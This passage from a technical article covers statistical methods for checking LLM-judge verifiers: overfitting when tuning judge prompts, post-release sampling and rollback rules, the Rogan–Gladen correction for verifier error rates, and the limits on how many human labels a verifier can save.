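Only the held-out answers on which A and B disagree need to be labelled by hand, because the rest don't affect the comparison. Among 500 new answers, they would disagree on about 20. Checking those would show that A was right on about 17 and B on about three, for a p-value of about 0.003.

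### Two measured gaps

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* used 540 hand-scored outputs to tune its judge's prompt and held out another 108. It tuned the prompt using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview alone, then ran the finished version on other models. Agreement is measured here by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

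| Judge | Agreement on tuning items | Agreement on held-out items | Exact matches, tuning to held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% to 48.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% to 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% to 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% to 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% to 70.4% |

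Only DeepSeek, the model used in the tuning, matched the human scores less often on the held-out items than on the tuning items, which is consistent with overfitting. Every other judge matched them more often, so harder items don't seem to explain the drop. The evidence isn't conclusive, because with 108 items DeepSeek's drop in exact matches could be chance, and DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning items.

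The choice of judge affected the study's main finding. The researchers wanted to know whether models describe false statements less faithfully than true ones. The difference was 0.05 on a five-point scale with Kimi as the judge and 0.18 with DeepSeek.

The other gap is in Wahi's code-quality judge, which fell from 80% exact matches on the 15 tuning directories to 51.9% on all 54. If the prompt still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, but two other causes probably contributed. The tuning set was small, and even without tuning, a result of 12 out of 15 has a 95% interval from 52% to 96%. Also, the reference scores for the other 39 came from a model, so the standard there was slightly different.

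### Sampling accepted items after release

No benchmark matches live items exactly, so precision needs measuring again once the new prompt is in use. The direct method is to draw accepted items at random, have people judge them, and calculate the share that are correct. This doesn't require knowing the base rate or the verifier's recall. If 84 of 100 sampled acceptances are correct, precision is about 84%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 90%. A sample of 400 would narrow the margin to about 3.5 points either way.

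Sampling only accepted items saves a lot of reading when correct items are rare. At a base rate of 5%, prompt A accepts 64 of every 1,000 items, so a reviewer sampling from all items would have to read about 1,600 to find 100 accepted ones.

Keeping the old prompt running in the background makes the sample more informative. Reviewers can then take 50 items that both prompts accept and 50 that only the new one accepts, and weight each result by the size of its group. On the physics answers, the two groups have 284 and 41 items, with precisions of 95% and 15%, for a combined precision of 85%. The margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 7 for a plain sample of 100. The second group also shows reviewers what the new prompt has added.

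A sample of acceptances can't show how many correct items the verifier rejects. At a 5% base rate, prompt A's 936 rejections per 1,000 items include only about five correct items, so a sample of 200 rejections would contain one on average. If people can see that their items were rejected, their complaints are an easier way to find these misses, though not everyone will complain.

#### A rollback rule

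A team should decide before release what result would make it restore the old prompt. Otherwise the people who wrote the new one will be tempted to explain away a bad sample. For the physics verifier, the rule could be:

- Every week, two people judge 100 randomly chosen acceptances without seeing the verifier's reasons.
- If 11 or more are wrong, the team restores the old prompt the same day, together with the model version and settings it ran on.
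- Before trying the new prompt again, someone reads the items that only the new prompt accepted.

With prompt B in use, this rule has about a 90% chance of triggering in the first week. With a verifier as precise as prompt A, it would trigger in about 1% of weeks, or a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is tolerable if restoring the old prompt is quick and a second sample can show whether an alarm was false.

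The limit of 11 depends on the base rate. If only 5% of live items are correct, even the old prompt, prompt A, has a precision of about 70%, so the rule would trigger almost every week. The team should first measure prompt A's precision on live items and set the limit from that.

When an edit lowers the pass rate on the tuning cases, Wahi's tuning system allows up to three attempts at repair and then automatically returns to the last prompt that worked. This guards against edits that lower the measured score, but it would have kept prompt B, which raised it. It can also undo a good edit. In one case, a new prompt made the agent return a list when the scoring program expected a different format. This crashed the program, so correct answers could get a pass rate of 0%. If the pass rate drops suddenly, it is worth checking the software before blaming the prompt.

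Restoring the old prompt doesn't undo actions already taken on the new prompt's verdicts, such as giving students credit or merging code. The team can run the old prompt over everything accepted since the release and recheck the items it rejects. If the verdicts were used as rewards to train a model, the team may also have to return to a version of the model saved before the change.

### Correcting a count for the verifier's errors

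Many teams use a verifier to estimate what share of a system's answers are correct. The acceptance rate is a poor estimate because it includes wrong answers the verifier accepted, and it changes whenever someone edits the prompt. The same 1,000 physics answers have an acceptance rate of 28.4% under prompt A and 32.5% under prompt B. A team that switched prompts between two reports could think the system had improved by four points.

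Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that acceptances come from two groups. With π for the share of correct items,

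acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Precision is then π × TPR divided by the acceptance rate. This estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates in the formula.

| Prompt in use | Acceptance rate | Error rates used | Estimated share correct | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.4% | A's true rates | 30.0% | 95% |
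| B | 32.5% | B's true rates | 30.0% | 85% |
| B | 32.5% | A's true rates, now out of date | 34.7% | 96% |
| B | 32.5% | B's rates from the faulty labels | 33.5% | 94% |

With the right rates, both prompts give the true share of correct items, 30%. With A's old rates, the estimate for B is 34.7%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 32.5%. The implied precision is even more misleading, because it makes the new prompt look slightly more precise than the old one when it is ten points less precise. At a base rate of 5%, the old rates would put the share of correct items at 10.5% and precision at 84%, when the true precision is 41%. Rates measured on the faulty labels only reproduce the share of answers labeled "correct".

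Wrong rates sometimes produce an impossible estimate. If prompt A accepted only 1.5% of a batch, its rates would imply that −0.6% of the items were correct. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed rates. Most stale rates are harder to detect because they produce plausible estimates, such as 34.7%.

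*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proves, for a related estimator, that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that collecting more verdicts doesn't remove. More verdicts only reduce the random error, so the confidence interval narrows around a biased value. An error in the FPR shifts the estimate more than an equal error in the TPR, by a factor equal to the ratio of wrong items to correct ones. If 5% of items are correct, that factor is 19.

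Even newly measured rates may be too imprecise when correct items are rare. If the team measures prompt B's FPR as 7% on 200 wrong answers, the standard error is 1.8 points. If 5% of the answers are actually correct, this error alone gives the corrected estimate a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%.

#### When the error rates change by themselves

A verifier's error rates also depend on the items it grades, so they can change even if the prompt stays the same. Fiedler had two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, one judge's J (TPR − FPR) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, hardly better than guessing. The other judge's values were 0.53 and 0.18. A comparison that used one set of rates for both models could show the worse model as better, with high confidence.

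The correction is fragile because it divides by J, which multiplies any mismatch in the rates by 1/J. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model's answers and reached 0.6 for the other's, correcting with shared rates did worse than not correcting at all.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had more success assuming that a judge accepts valid and invalid feedback at the same rates for every system. They asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. With a J of about 0.2, systems whose true precision ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% would differ by only about two points in acceptance rate. The researchers estimated each judge's rates from five systems with human labels and used them to predict the precision of another. The largest error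 was 1.2 points. The assumption evidently held well enough for feedback on student programs but failed for Fiedler's biology questions, so a team has to test it on its own items. The test takes a lot of work. Labelling the five systems that Jain and colleagues added took about 200 hours.

Prediction-powered inference is a safer method for monitoring because it measures the verifier's bias on a fresh sample each time. Suppose prompt B accepts 32.5% of 10,000 new answers. People judge 200 of them and find that B accepted five more answers than were correct, an excess of 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting that excess gives an estimated accuracy of 30%. The method needs new human labels for each system, but it doesn't depend on old error rates.

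### Certifying a system with an imperfect verifier

Sometimes the question is whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a statistical test that combines a small human-labelled set with a large set of verdicts. In their terms a "positive" is a flagged failure, which here means a rejection. The test works as follows:

1. Measure on the human-labelled set how often the verifier rejects wrong items and how often it rejects correct ones.
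2. Use those rates to convert the limit on failures into a limit on rejections.
3. Lower that limit to allow for chance in the verdicts and in the two measured rates.
4. Certify the system only if its rejection rate is below the lowered limit.

Prompt A rejects 98% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. A 25% limit on failures therefore corresponds to a 32% limit on rejections (0.10 + 0.88 × 0.25). With 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels, 20 of them for wrong answers, the safety margin needed to keep the risk of certifying a bad system at 5% lowers the rejection limit to 27.6%.

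| Method | Highest estimated failure rate that passes, for a limit of 25% |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels, no verifier | 17.9% |
| Verifier with rates measured on those 100 labels | 20.0% |
| Verifier with exactly known rates | 24.1% |

The verifier helps, but most of its potential benefit is lost because 100 labels give only rough estimates of its rates. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap and prove that it remains with any finite set of human labels. In the example, nearly 90% of the uncertainty comes from the rejection rate on correct answers, so labelling more correct answers would help most. Their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies agree with the theory, although prediction-powered methods were often better at certifying systems that deserved certification.

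They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and to measure its rates. A prompt that scored best on 100 items probably had some luck on them, so its measured rates will be too good and the test will certify too easily. The rates should come from items that weren't used to choose the prompt.

### How many human labels a verifier can save

All these methods still need people to label items, and a verifier can reduce that work only so far. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that when the verifier is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the required human labels by more than half, however many verdicts the verifier supplies.

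Even with unlimited verdicts, a verifier can reduce the number of human labels a team needs by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. The proof shows that this saving cannot exceed half if the verifier agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated system is right. In tests on two benchmarks, with models from 2023 and 2024, the largest possible saving was often well below half. It exceeded half only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

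Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with the truth 90% of the time, have no overall bias, and still save nothing. This can happen when nearly all items are correct and the judge accepts nearly everything, so its verdicts carry no information about which items are wrong.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The physics verifier has an answer key, and its verdicts are right far more often than the 30% of answers that are correct. Its savings can therefore be larger, and they depend on the prompt:

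| Share of answers that are correct | Human labels still needed with A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 39% | 66% |

At the lower base rate, a team that switches from A to B needs about 70% more human labels to estimate the share of correct answers equally well.
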